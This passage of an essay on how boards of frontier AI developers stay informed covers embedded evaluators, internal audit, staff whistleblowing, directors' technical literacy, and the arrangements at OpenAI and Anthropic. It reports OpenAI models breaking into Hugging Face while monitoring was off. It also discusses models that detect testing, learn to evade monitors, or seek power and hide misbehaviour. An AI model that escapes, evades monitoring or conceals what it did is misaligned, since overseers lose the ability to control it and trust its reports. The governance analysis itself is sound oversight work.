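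If the company still refuses, the auditors should tell the board that they can offer only limited assurance and explain which conclusions are less reliable as a result. Directors should also receive a list of every request for information that executives refused or delayed. The list would be quick to read, and directors might learn more from a refusal than from the audit.

### External evaluators inside the company

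Internal auditors depend on the company for their income, so a board also needs people whose income doesn't depend on it. In September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with the same kind of access as employees. Later that month, both companies promised outside assessments in a White House accord.

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, was published on 18 September, before the accord. The signatories asked that evaluators control what they write and do no other significant business with the company, and that no payment depend on the findings. They also wanted several evaluators at each company, free to disclose where they disagreed with each other and with staff.

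Anthropic moved first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving METR this kind of access. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic withheld customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. It can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question. Other evaluators start with less access, and those on the lowest tier need Anthropic's permission to publish.

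UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reported that Anthropic compared this arrangement to the inspectors that regulators place permanently in large banks. The comparison makes the arrangement sound somewhat stronger than it is, because bank inspectors work for a regulator that can punish the bank, whereas METR can only publish its findings.

On 5 November 2026, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, on how much AI was speeding up research there. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors move faster.

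That may be a good reason to keep the evidence from the public, but not from directors. A board with an embedded evaluator should receive the unredacted report and meet the evaluator without executives present. The agreement should explicitly provide for both, or the evaluator may not know whether it can talk to directors. In October, Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a repost of a CNBC article, still listed the evaluators' reporting structure among the unanswered questions.

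OpenAI has not gone as far. On 16 November it signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire for what it calls a first phase of assessments. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that the terms give them less than the employee-level access Altman had pledged. METR's first assessment, for instance, concerns a single training run. The criticism seems right for now, though OpenAI may widen access later.

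Apollo's terms show what such agreements can keep out of a published report. A team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo can't publish anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from published rumours, but it could keep the most candid things staff say out of the report. Directors could hear those in a private meeting with Apollo if the agreement allowed one.

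Not every outside firm working with an AI company acts as a check on its management. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will mainly serve OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Its work is useful but closer to consulting than to oversight.

An evaluator can be financially independent of an AI company and still depend on it for access. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, states on its *Featured Research* page that it takes no payment for this work, though companies including Anthropic and OpenAI have given it access and tokens, which are credits for running their models. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026, so it has little need for fees from Anthropic. But Anthropic chooses its evaluators, and METR needs its permission to get access. A board can reduce this dependence by approving the choice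 of evaluator itself and requiring executives to explain any decision not to renew.

More access also gives attackers another target. METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. Working on the company's laptops and in its offices, as METR does at Anthropic, should reduce this risk.

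Even a well-placed evaluator may not resolve much. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warned that talk of auditing had run ahead of the science, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether models might try to undermine human control. METR likewise said that much of the redacted evidence at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations. Apollo Research cautioned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedded evaluations may achieve little if companies give the findings little weight in their decisions. A board can give the findings weight by refusing to vote on a release until it has read them and the executives' written reply.

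### Meeting safety staff without executives

Directors can learn a lot by talking to the people who test, monitor and secure the models. Two directors could meet six of these staff for an hour, four times a year, without executives present. This would take four hours a year from each director and 24 hours of staff time in total, which is much less time than any of the other channels would take.

Directors should choose whom to meet from a staff list and hold the meetings on fixed dates. If executives choose who comes, directors will mostly meet people who agree with the executives. Fixed dates mean that staff don't have to ask for a meeting, which would mark those who attend as complainers.

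A good way for directors to start is to show staff the front sheet the board last received and ask whether it matches what they saw. This tests the executives' account directly and doesn't require directors to know what to ask about. Directors could then ask what the team requested and did not get.

The staff's answers also have limits, because people tend to think their own project is either the safest or the most neglected in the company, and a confident speaker can dominate a group of six. Directors should treat what they hear as a reason to ask for documents. They should also avoid repeating remarks that the chief executive could easily trace to one person.

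### A way for staff to reach the board

In scheduled meetings, directors hear only from the people invited, and only on the dates set. Schuett proposed that internal audit also serve as a contact point for whistleblowers. In Schuett's example, an engineer sees early signs of power-seeking in a model, but the research lead threatens to fire anyone who speaks up. The auditors could report the engineer's concern to the board without disclosing it outside the company.

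In October 2024, Anthropic said in its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, that staff could anonymously report breaches of the policy to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was responsible for carrying it out. The company said it would protect those staff from retaliation. Reports about the officer's own conduct would go to one or more directors, and the officer would regularly update the board on substantial cases. Anthropic has since replaced that version of the policy.

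The policy offered anonymity and a route to directors, both of which a frightened employee needs. But employees could go directly to directors only with complaints about one officer. As written, the policy would still send a report that the chief executive had misled the board to a colleague of the chief executive first, and that colleague would decide how to describe it to directors. The policy also covered only breaches of the framework, and a dangerous practice may not break any written rule.

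Two changes would fix most of this. Employees should be able to report any severe risk, whether or not it breaches the framework, and to report it directly to a named independent director or the head of internal audit. Reports about any executive should always go to one of these two people. Anonymity will still be imperfect, since readers can often identify who wrote a detailed report about a team of eight, so protection from retaliation has to work even when everyone knows who reported.

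### The warnings about monitoring at OpenAI

An episode at OpenAI in 2026 shows how a staff channel could fail. Months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, two employees emailed top executives to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. According to a New York Times report republished by DT Next, the executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said the company added no new security measures.

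An OpenAI spokesman said the company takes such concerns seriously and has internal channels for them. The Times is suing OpenAI over copyright, but its reporters saw the messages, so the employees almost certainly sent them. The warning also turned out to matter, because monitoring was not running on the model that escaped. But executives at a large developer must receive many warnings, and newspapers seldom write about the ones that come to nothing.

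The Times did not report whether directors saw the emails. On 9 September Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) separately asked OpenAI when its Safety and Security Committee had learned of the breaches.

A rule that executives must tell the board when they overrule a safety objection might not have helped. It would have applied only if reviewing the tests was part of the employees' jobs, and it would have relied on the executives who dismissed the warning to report it. A direct route to internal audit would have worked better, because whether monitoring is running on a test is a factual question. An auditor could probably have checked within a day and told the board before the tests went any further.

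### The dismissed researchers' letter

The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation and that Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently.

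On 8 October the three published an open letter to OpenAI's board members, its Safety and Security Committee and two advisory groups. They asked the company to preserve its ability to monitor advanced models and to keep its commitment to embed outside assessors. They also wrote that their dismissals had left former colleagues afraid to speak.

OpenAI says the three mishandled sensitive information. In a statement quoted by Financial Express, its research leaders said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies and "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". They said the decisions had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, and that OpenAI does not dismiss people for doing so. The company also told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no specifics.

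The researchers deny wrongdoing. Korbak said OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR. He described that communication as his job. Wang said OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for opening an executive's email. She said the company had given her access to the inbox for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked. By her account, she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. According to the letter, the researchers did not leak anything to the press.

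The public evidence can't settle which side is right. Both could be partly right, because someone can break a rule on confidential information while trying in good faith to raise a concern. The researchers feared, among other things, that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its work with METR, but OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR the following month.

The dispute resembles an earlier one. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher OpenAI dismissed in 2024, has said the company told him he was dismissed rather than warned because he had shared a security memo with directors. The official reason was again leaking information. Because developers do have secrets worth protecting, employees cannot easily tell whether such an accusation is genuine or a pretext, and many will say nothing to be safe.

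A board could publish a short internal list of what staff may tell directors, auditors and evaluators, and who must approve anything beyond it. According to the letter, OpenAI was still developing its rules during the investigation, and Balesni had coordinated with board members and received their support. If so, informal contact with directors did not make it clear to everyone what he was allowed to do.

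The board could also bar the company from dismissing anyone who has recently reported a risk, or who works with an evaluator, until independent directors have reviewed the decision. The directors should have a lawyer who does not report to management read the investigation file. This would delay a few justified dismissals by about a week, but the company could suspend the person's access in the meantime. If the file supported the decision, the company could tell worried staff that independent directors had checked it, which would persuade them more than a statement from the managers involved.

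AI may weaken the staff channel in another way, because employees can report only what they notice, and fewer people will see each decision closely if models do more of the research. A board that expects this should rely more on auditors with access to the logs.

### Mistrust and factions

Many chief executives would object that all this undermines them. Employees who lose an argument could take it to the board. An ambitious executive could complain to directors about a rival or the chief executive, and directors who hear only one side might believe the complaints. A chief executive who expects this may tell the board less, as Adams and Ferreira's model predicts, and may start treating outspoken staff as informants.

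This objection has some merit, especially when the contacts are secret. OpenAI's crisis in 2023 followed private approaches to directors from executives, and the secrecy did not help either side trust the other afterwards. But the same model also implies that boards do better when they can learn the facts without relying on the chief executive. The objection is also weaker against a meeting held every quarter regardless of what anyone thinks of the chief executive, because a routine meeting doesn't imply an accusation.

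The chief executive should know about every channel that gives directors independent information and see most of what comes through it. Audit findings can go to the chief executive and the board at the same time, and the chief executive can reply in writing. Directors should not use meetings with staff to give instructions or reopen decisions that belong to management. When they hear a serious claim, they should look for documents before acting and then ask the chief executive about it, unless the claim is about the chief executive's own honesty or asking could expose the person who made it.

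## How much technical knowledge directors need

Auditors, evaluators and safety staff can give directors information that the chief executive has not edited. But directors who can't understand it will rely on whoever explains it, usually an executive.

### What a literate director can do

A technically literate director can read the evaluation results in a safety report, ask what the tests could have missed, tell a failed safeguard from an untested one, and notice what the report omits. Directors don't need to know how to write code or train a model to do this.

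To read a test result, directors mostly need to know how much it proves. Suppose a company tries a new monitor on 20 bad actions and it catches them all. A monitor that misses 14 percent of bad actions would still catch all 20 about one time in twenty. As a rule of thumb, if *n* independent tests produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. That is 15 percent after 20 tests, and it takes about 300 tests without a failure to rule out a rate above 1 percent.

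The rule works only if the tests resemble real use, which they often don't. Testers may look only for problems they have already seen. They may give a model too little time or too few tools to show what it can do, or the model may detect that it is being tested and behave better than usual.

A safeguard that failed needs a different response from one that was never used. In the Hugging Face break-in, for example, monitoring was not running on the model that escaped. A director told only that monitoring hadn't stopped the break-in might have demanded a better monitor, when the company first needed to make sure one was running.

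Directors can most easily spot omissions by comparing a report with the previous one and with the list of tests that the safety framework requires. If the last report covered nine tests and this one covers eight, someone should explain why one is missing.

A board can test these skills in an hour. Internal audit takes an old safety report on a decision whose outcome the company now knows, removes one important result, and gives the rest to each director. The directors write down what they would ask before voting. They do this separately because in a group most of them would wait for the most technical person to speak. A director passes by asking about the missing result and also asking at least one question whose answer would have changed the decision. Some directors will dislike being tested, but those who can't find the gap will probably miss similar gaps in new reports.

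### Three directors read the same finding

Developers publish many of their test results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany a model. In its July 2026 account of its long-horizon model, OpenAI similarly reported that when it replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved, its new monitoring caught considerably more of the bad actions.

| Director | Questions | What the answers could change |
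|---|---|---|
| Lay | Does the monitoring work now? What happens if you are wrong? Does anyone on the safety team object? | An objection could delay the vote. Otherwise "it caught most of them" would probably settle the matter. |
| Literate | How many situations did you replay, and how many bad actions got through? Did you design the monitoring around these same incidents? How would it do on misbehaviour that nobody has noticed yet? | The board could limit access until the monitoring passes a test on new cases. |
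| Specialist | Did the model continue from the recorded steps or start the task afresh? If you train it on the alerts, could it learn to avoid them? How many harmless actions does the monitoring flag? | The company might have to redesign the test, or plan for the monitoring to get worse over time. |

The lay director's question about objections is as good as any the specialist asks. But only a technically literate director would notice that OpenAI tested its monitoring on incidents it already knew about. Monitoring designed around those incidents should do well on them, so good results would be weak evidence that it can catch new ones.

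The specialist is most useful for judging executives' answers. Suppose executives say that the monitoring wrongly flags only one harmless action in a thousand. The specialist would work out that a model taking a million actions a day would produce about a thousand false alarms daily, and would ask who reads them.

### Studies of expert directors

There are too few frontier developers for a statistical study of their boards, so the evidence comes from other companies. In *Financial Expertise of Directors* (2007 manuscript, published 2008), Güner, Malmendier and Tate classified the main job of every outside director at 282 large non-financial American companies from 1988 to 2001. They then looked at what those companies did when bankers sat on their boards.

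Companies with a commercial banker on the board took out loans about $347 million larger, after allowing for company size and other differences. Most of the extra money went to companies that could already borrow easily, which also had worse investment prospects than their peers. When a director's own bank was lending, loans were $911 million larger among these companies and $213 million larger among companies short of finance. Companies with investment bankers on the board made worse acquisitions, and their shares lost about one percentage point more in the five days around a bid. Financial experts whose employers had nothing to gain made no measurable difference.

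Companies may invite bankers onto the board because they already plan to borrow, which makes it hard to tell what effect the bankers have. Güner and colleagues addressed this problem for one of their results, that a banker's presence weakened the link between a company's investment and the cash it earned. Many banks failed from the late 1970s onwards, so companies that happened to fill board seats between 1976 and 1985 had fewer bankers to choose from. Years later, their boards still had fewer bankers, for reasons that had little to do with their current plans. A comparison based on this difference gave a similar result, though with less statistical certainty. The same comparison using directors appointed from 1966 to 1975, before the crisis, found no effect, as expected. They had no such method for the acquisitions.

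Evidence from banks suggests that expert directors may not restrain a company. Minton, Taillard and Williamson (2014), in *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance*, found that American banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk before the 2007–2008 financial crisis and performed worse during it. Their 2010 draft, *Do Independence and Financial Expertise of the Board Matter for Risk Taking and Performance?*, covered 193 to 322 institutions a year, each with over $1 billion in assets. Experts made up 22 percent of independent directors in 2003 and 27 percent in 2008, and about a quarter of the institutions had none. Large banks with more experts held less capital to absorb losses but were no more exposed to property loans. Banks with a larger share of independent directors, expert or not, took less risk.

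### Why expertise can increase risk

In a 2011 summary of the research, Minton and colleagues offered two explanations. One is that experts understand what risk is worth to shareholders. Suppose a bank has $100 in assets, of which $5 belongs to shareholders and the rest to depositors whom the government insures. A bet with equal odds of gaining $10 or losing $15 loses $2.50 on average. But shareholders can lose only their $5, so they gain $2.50 on average. A director who understands this and owes a duty to shareholders has a reason to approve the bet.

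The other explanation is that experts are comfortable with complicated products and so are more willing to let the bank use them. This probably applies better to AI developers. The directors of a nonprofit parent have no shareholders to enrich, but a director who has spent ten years building models may have seen them behave oddly so often that a new example seems routine.

Neither explanation is proven, and the experts may not have caused the extra risk. A bank that wants to take risks may recruit finance professionals because they understand its business. Minton and colleagues found no sign that powerful chief executives were choosing experts to rubber-stamp their plans, but they had no equivalent of the banking crisis that Güner and colleagues used. They acknowledged in the draft that banks that wanted to take risks might have done even worse without experts. Results also differ between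 countries. *Financial Experts on the Board* (Apergis, 2019) found that financial experts at British banks were associated with higher risk but also with better performance.

Directors' expertise seems to help more when it matches what they have to check. Güner and colleagues cite research showing that companies corrected their published accounts less often when their audit committees included directors with accounting or similar qualifications. Technical literacy is closer to accounting expertise than to a banker's expertise.

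### The MIT figure that consultants quote

*Digitally Savvy Boards* (Weill, Woerner and colleagues, 2025), from a research centre at MIT, gives a more favourable figure, classing 26 percent of boards at large listed American companies as "digitally and AI savvy". A program searched the biographies of 28,779 directors at 2,788 companies for 162 words linked to newer technologies, and a board counted as savvy if at least three of its directors qualified. Companies with savvy boards earned a return on equity 10.9 percentage points above their industry's average, while the others were 3.8 points below it.

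Consultants like this result, and CFI.co's *Boards and AI* (2026) and *The AI reckoning* (2026), a management article, both repeat it with too little caution. Successful companies find it easier to attract fashionable directors, and the study cannot separate this from any effect directors have on performance. The researchers also changed their search words. When they reused their 2019 list, 72 percent of boards qualified, up from 24 percent, and the link with performance had disappeared. It returned once they wrote a new list. Their explanation, that the old knowledge had become universal, is plausible, but choosing a new measure after the old one stops showing a link also makes a chance finding more likely. About seventy member organisations, including several consulting firms, support the centre.

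The MIT study may not measure knowledge of AI. It found three qualifying directors on 26 percent of boards, which means that at least 7 percent of all directors qualified. But The Conference Board's *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges* found that only 2.7 percent of S&P 500 directors disclosed AI expertise in 2025, up from 1.5 percent in 2021. The samples differ, but the words the MIT study used to identify qualifying directors probably also include people who have managed technology without studying how models fail.

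### What directors say about their own knowledge

Directors themselves think they know too little about AI. In a 2026 survey of company directors by the accounting firm PwC, 71 percent named AI as the board capability most in need of strengthening. The figure comes from PwC's *Board oversight of AI transformation*, which cited the survey before the survey was published and did not give the number of respondents. Corporate Board Member's *What Directors Think 2026* (2026) surveyed over 200 directors of American listed companies in autumn 2025 with the Diligent Institute, whose parent company sells software to boards. It reported growing interest in recruiting AI specialists and found that 53 percent of directors don't often receive real-time data between meetings. PwC and the Diligent Institute's parent company both sell help with the problems these surveys found, though the Conference Board's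 count of director biographies supports the same conclusion.

Companies also use the word "expertise" loosely. The accounting firm EY found that nearly half of the Fortune 100 mentioned AI when describing their directors' qualifications in 2025, up from 26 percent a year earlier (reported in Corporate Compliance Insights, 2025). The experience they cited ranged from running a company with AI projects to holding a certificate in AI ethics. A board would learn more from the one-hour exercise described above than from either of these qualifications.

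Most of these directors oversee companies that buy AI, so their answers are weak evidence about boards at frontier developers. Only 245 of 3,048 American companies disclosed any board oversight of AI, according to ISS's *Mind the Governance Gap* (2026). A frontier developer could disclose such oversight and still have a board that lacks the technical knowledge to question a safety test.

### Where to put the expertise

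A board can get technical knowledge in five ways, and it can combine them.

| Option | What it adds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One specialist director | Someone who can tell when a technical answer is wrong | The others defer, and nobody can check the specialist |
| Several specialists | They can disagree with each other and cover for one who has a conflict of interest | Few qualified people have no ties to the industry |
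| A technical committee | Time to study full test results | The rest of the board may stop reading them |
| Independent advisers with their own budget | Current knowledge of a narrow question within days | They have no vote, and directors must know what to ask |
| Training for every director | The whole board can follow and question a report | It does not equip anyone to check a specialist's answer |

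The main danger of relying on a single specialist is that the other directors will defer to that person. If the specialist misses one serious flaw in five and everyone else follows them, the board also misses one in five. Adding a second specialist who catches half of those missed flaws reduces the rate to one in ten, and one with a very different background might catch more. The specialists should also speak last, after the other directors have written down their own views of the report.

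One board chair told the MIT researchers that a single technical director had changed little and that two "talked mostly to each other", but that with three, technology came up in every discussion. This is one person's recollection, and three seats would be a lot for a small board. Another director said that creating a technology committee had raised the share of time the full board spent on technology strategy from about 20 to 40 percent. If so, a committee doesn't necessarily make the other directors lose interest.

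Industry ties matter because the bankers studied by Güner and colleagues knew a great deal about lending, but their knowledge seems to have mostly served their banks. Many AI specialists have worked for a developer, own shares in one or rely on one for research funding. A board that excluded all of them would have few people to choose from, so it should ask candidates to declare shares, grants and job offers, and keep those it appoints out of decisions that affect those interests. A specialist who helped invent a safety technique also has a personal stake in hearing that it works.

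Technical knowledge also becomes outdated. Directors in the Güner sample had served nine years on average. If the length of task that models can finish keeps doubling every four months, it will grow about 500-fold in a three-year term, and faster if AI speeds up research. Boards are often slow to replace people, even though more than half the directors in PwC's *2025 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* (2025) thought at least one colleague should be replaced. To stay current, a specialist could spend several days a year watching evaluators work, and the whole board could repeat the one-hour exercise annually with a recent report.

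A sensible combination for most frontier developers is training for every director, two specialists with different backgrounds, and advisers whom directors can hire without asking executives to approve the cost. Twenty hours of training would take 8 percent of a director's 250 hours in the first year. A committee makes sense once the board has enough members to staff one.

### Paul Christiano joins OpenAI's board

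Directors Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman led OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee when it was formed (OpenAI, 2024). None of them was an AI safety researcher. Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who studies AI safety and how models withstand attack, later joined the board and the committee, which he now chairs.

In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. He is also a non-voting observer on the company's board. Christiano led alignment research (work on making models do what people intend) at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. He helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgments of their answers. He later founded a nonprofit research group and then worked on evaluating frontier models for the US government.

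He is still a senior technical adviser at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to the announcement, he will recuse himself there from all model evaluations and all matters related to OpenAI. This stops him from judging OpenAI's models for the government while overseeing the company, but it also prevents him from helping the center evaluate other developers' models. The announcement mentions no recusal from decisions at OpenAI. The board would do well to decide in advance whether he takes part in any that concern the center.

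Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over three years, which implies an average of about 6 percent a year in the second and third years. He called the numbers subjective and did not claim to have a model behind them. He argued that AI may soon automate AI research, that this feedback could produce superintelligent systems within months, and that training models to maximize reward may push them to seek power and hide what they have done. He was very uncertain about the timing, which he thought could be anywhere from several months to several years.

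Christiano also wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. A headline on Raj's report, *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*, made this sound like a judgment of OpenAI alone. Christiano had said that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices in particular.

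The experts in the bank study seem to have been too comfortable with risk, but Christiano is unlikely to have that problem. He can also ask a specialist's questions about OpenAI's monitoring and judge the answers. His firm public views might lead him to give too little weight to evidence that a model is safe. The bigger danger is that other directors will leave the specialist's questions to him and Kolter, who both come from AI safety research and may share some blind spots.

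### The case for judgement

*The AI reckoning* argues that directors need to understand how AI changes competition in their industry, but not necessarily the technology itself. That advice is reasonable for a retailer or an insurer, but it fits a frontier developer badly because its technology is both the product and the main source of danger.

Some of what OpenAI's directors found out required no knowledge of machine learning. They learned about the Startup Fund at a dinner party, and Helen Toner checked the GPT-4 approvals by asking for the paperwork. In the bank study, independence rather than expertise was associated with lower risk.

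This argument is persuasive when executives hide things or forget to report them. It is less persuasive when test results arrive on time and in full, because good judgement cannot help much if the director misreads them. A board should therefore make technical literacy a minimum requirement, but choose directors mainly for judgement and willingness to oppose a chief executive. That willingness is much harder to teach than how to read a safety report, which most capable people can probably learn in a few days.

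### Using AI to read the papers

Directors who struggle with the reading may turn to AI tools. In its 2026 survey, PwC found that 40 percent of directors use AI in their oversight work, up from 35 percent a year earlier. In *Board effectiveness* (2026), a survey of 523 executives by PwC and The Conference Board, 99 percent thought boards should use AI for this work.

AI tools suit tasks whose results a director can check, such as explaining a term, listing what changed since the last report, comparing a report with the tests the safety framework requires, and suggesting questions. Summaries are riskier, because a director who reads only the summary cannot see what it left out. CFI.co also suggests using AI to assess chief executives continuously and compare them with their peers. But the chief executive of a frontier developer has few peers, and most of the data would come from the executives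 being assessed.

The most convenient tool would usually be the company's own model, which is capable and already cleared to handle secrets. But staff who run the system might be able to read directors' questions and tell executives what the board is worried about. Executives could also influence the model's instructions or choose which documents it sees. If the report is about that model or a closely related one, directors would be relying on the model to describe evidence against itself or its close relation. If Christiano is right that training could lead models to hide their misbehavior, the summary might be least reliable when the report contained serious evidence of it. Even a well-behaved model could repeat the mistakes of a related model that helped write the report.

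A competitor's model would avoid some of these problems, but the board would be sending the company's secrets to a rival. A better choice is an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run on computers the board's advisers control. It might be less capable than the company's best model, but comparing two reports doesn't require the best model.

Before directors rely on the tool, the advisers should test it by removing or altering 20 results in old reports and counting how many changes it finds. Even if it finds all 20, it could still miss up to 15 percent of such changes, so directors should read the worst results in the original report before they vote on a release. The advisers should run this test early, because if AI speeds up research, the reports will get longer, models will write more of them, and it will be harder to find people with time to check the tool's answers by hand.

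## Checking the board arrangements of today's AI developers

Outsiders assessing whether a developer's board is well informed have to rely on published documents, such as safety frameworks, share prospectuses and agreements with regulators. These show what a company has promised its directors, which may differ from what the directors receive. The promises still matter because directors will find it hard to insist on a report that nobody promised them.

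### How to read the documents

Five questions cover most of what matters in a developer's board arrangements: who receives what information, by when, from whom, whether the recipient can demand more, and whether anyone outside the company can tell that the information was delivered.

A good answer to the first question names both a recipient and a document. If a company promises to tell its "leadership" about a test result, it has promised to tell its executives, but not necessarily its directors. Promising directors "visibility" is weaker than promising them a report, because nobody can check afterwards whether they had visibility.

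Anthropic's public log of changes to its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, shows why specific deadlines matter (Anthropic, 2026). In the October 2024 entry, the company admitted that it had finished its latest tests three days after the policy's three-month limit. It then extended the limit to six months to avoid rushed testing. Readers relied on Anthropic to report the delay, but it counted as a delay only because the policy set a specific limit. A requirement for "regular" briefings sets no such limit, so it gives no way to tell whether a briefing is late.

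It also helps to compare the verbs in successive versions of a developer's safety framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) does this for Google DeepMind. In version 2.0, the company said it "will" update a model's safety case (the argument that the model is safe enough) as testers attack the model and threats change. In version 3.0, it said it "may" do so if it considers an update necessary. Lawyers have a reason to prefer the second wording, since California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though what counts as a violation is still unclear.

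Who sends information to the board matters because directors who hear only from the chief executive are in the same position as OpenAI's outside directors were in 2022. A right to demand more information helps, but directors can use it only on subjects they already know about.

When Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, he wrote that the rest of the world should judge all AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". By that standard, a dated, published report counts for more than a private briefing, even if the briefing is more candid.

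### OpenAI

At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee oversees safety on the board's behalf. Under the framework that Stelling and colleagues examined, the committee gets "visibility into processes" and can "require reports and information from OpenAI Leadership". The board can also reverse executives' decisions.

This right to demand information is about as strong as a board could ask for, but the rest of the arrangement is vaguer. Staff compile their test results in a Capabilities Report and send it to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group that advises management, but executives can make decisions without it. The passages that Stelling and colleagues quote do not require anyone to forward the report to directors, and they set no deadline.

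The committee's powers also rest on an agreement OpenAI reached with the attorneys general of California and Delaware when it restructured in October 2025. Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission* (2026) describes the result as two organisations, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and a public benefit corporation in which the Foundation owns about a quarter of the stock. The committee belongs to the Foundation and can order extra safeguards or stop a model's release, even when OpenAI's framework would allow the release.

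The agreement also requires the company's directors to consider only its mission, not shareholders' returns, when they decide questions of safety and security. The wording of the mission therefore matters. Mint reported that OpenAI had removed the word "safely" from the mission statement in its tax filing for 2024.

The agreement also required the Foundation to add a director who does not sit on the company's board, and the Foundation appointed Christiano about six weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical review of OpenAI's first year under the agreement, notes that only two of the Foundation's eleven directors are now outside the company's board. It concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent".

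That seems fair as a judgement on independence. The overlap has one advantage for the flow of information, since the nine directors on both boards hear whatever the company tells its own board. But they give the Foundation no second source, so executives who mislead the company's board also mislead most of the Foundation's. The Foundation's other two directors, Christiano and committee chair Zico Kolter, observe the company's board without voting, so they depend mostly on the same papers.

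OpenAI has been adding financial expertise to its board too. In July 2026 it appointed two bank chief executives, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY Mellon, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Expands Board With Fintech, Banking Leaders Ahead Of Potential IPO*. Vince chairs the audit committee. OpenAI's board also has a safety committee, which Boeing's lacked before the 737 MAX crashes. But Stelling and colleagues found no mention of internal audit in OpenAI's framework. Without its own auditors, the safety committee would have to rely on outside evaluators, or on staff who come forward, to check what executives tell it.

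Outsiders can tell very little about whether these arrangements work. No public record shows how often the committee meets or which papers it receives. The clearest evidence of its activity is the company's statement in July 2026 that the committee was overseeing the Hugging Face review. The two attorneys general are better placed than the public because they have a written agreement to enforce, but it is not publicly known whether they have asked for the committee's records.

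### Anthropic

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust sits above the board and can elect and remove a majority of the directors. Its members have no financial stake in the company, and their job is to keep Anthropic to its public purpose. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, the prospectus for Anthropic's planned share sale gives the Trust no direct power to dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. Trustees who lost confidence in him would have to persuade the directors or replace them.

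Anthropic's main safety document is the Risk Report, which it introduced in version 3.0 of its policy in February 2026 and has committed to publishing every three to six months. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that each report assesses the overall risk from Anthropic's models and gives the company's reasons for continuing to develop and release them. Directors therefore get a named document at a stated interval, which is more than OpenAI promises in its published text.

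However, the interval between reports is long. If capability doubles every 120 days, it grows 1.7 times in three months and 2.9 times in six. If research ran three times faster, capability would grow more than twentyfold in six months. Version 3.3, from May 2026, refines how Anthropic updates its assessment of individual models between reports. The log lists no deadline for these updates, so they cannot yet replace an event trigger.

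Anthropic's executives also decide much of what the reports cover. The reports cover every publicly released model, but they include an internal model only if Anthropic determines that it could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. A board that wants to hear about internal deployment should not depend on that judgement, because the people making it want to use the model.

The board and the Trust must both approve a Risk Report in one case, when Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what other developers are already creating. If a competitor has released a model that could help someone build a weapon, Anthropic could argue that releasing a similar one adds little danger. The argument may be correct, but every developer can make it about the others, so it makes sense to require approval from people who don't run the company.

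Williams and Freund suggested going further and requiring the board to approve the release of any model above a certain capability level. They thought this would be a relatively small burden. It would also keep directors better informed, because executives who need their votes have to explain what they are voting on.

Version 3.0 required an independent reviewer to examine a Risk Report only if the model was "highly capable", which is a very high bar, and if Anthropic considered the published version significantly redacted. Version 3.2, which took effect on 29 April 2026, made changes that matter more for the Trust than anything in the original rewrite. Anthropic must now brief the Trust regularly, and the Trust can request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve or reject the reviewers Anthropic chooses.

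METR's criticism of the February report's reasoning on automated research showed that outside review can change how much weight a report deserves. Under version 3.2, trustees can request such a review without waiting for executives to decide that a condition applies. The trustees' briefings are the weak point, because a trustee who hears only a reassuring summary has little reason to request a review, and the log does not include the briefings' frequency or contents.

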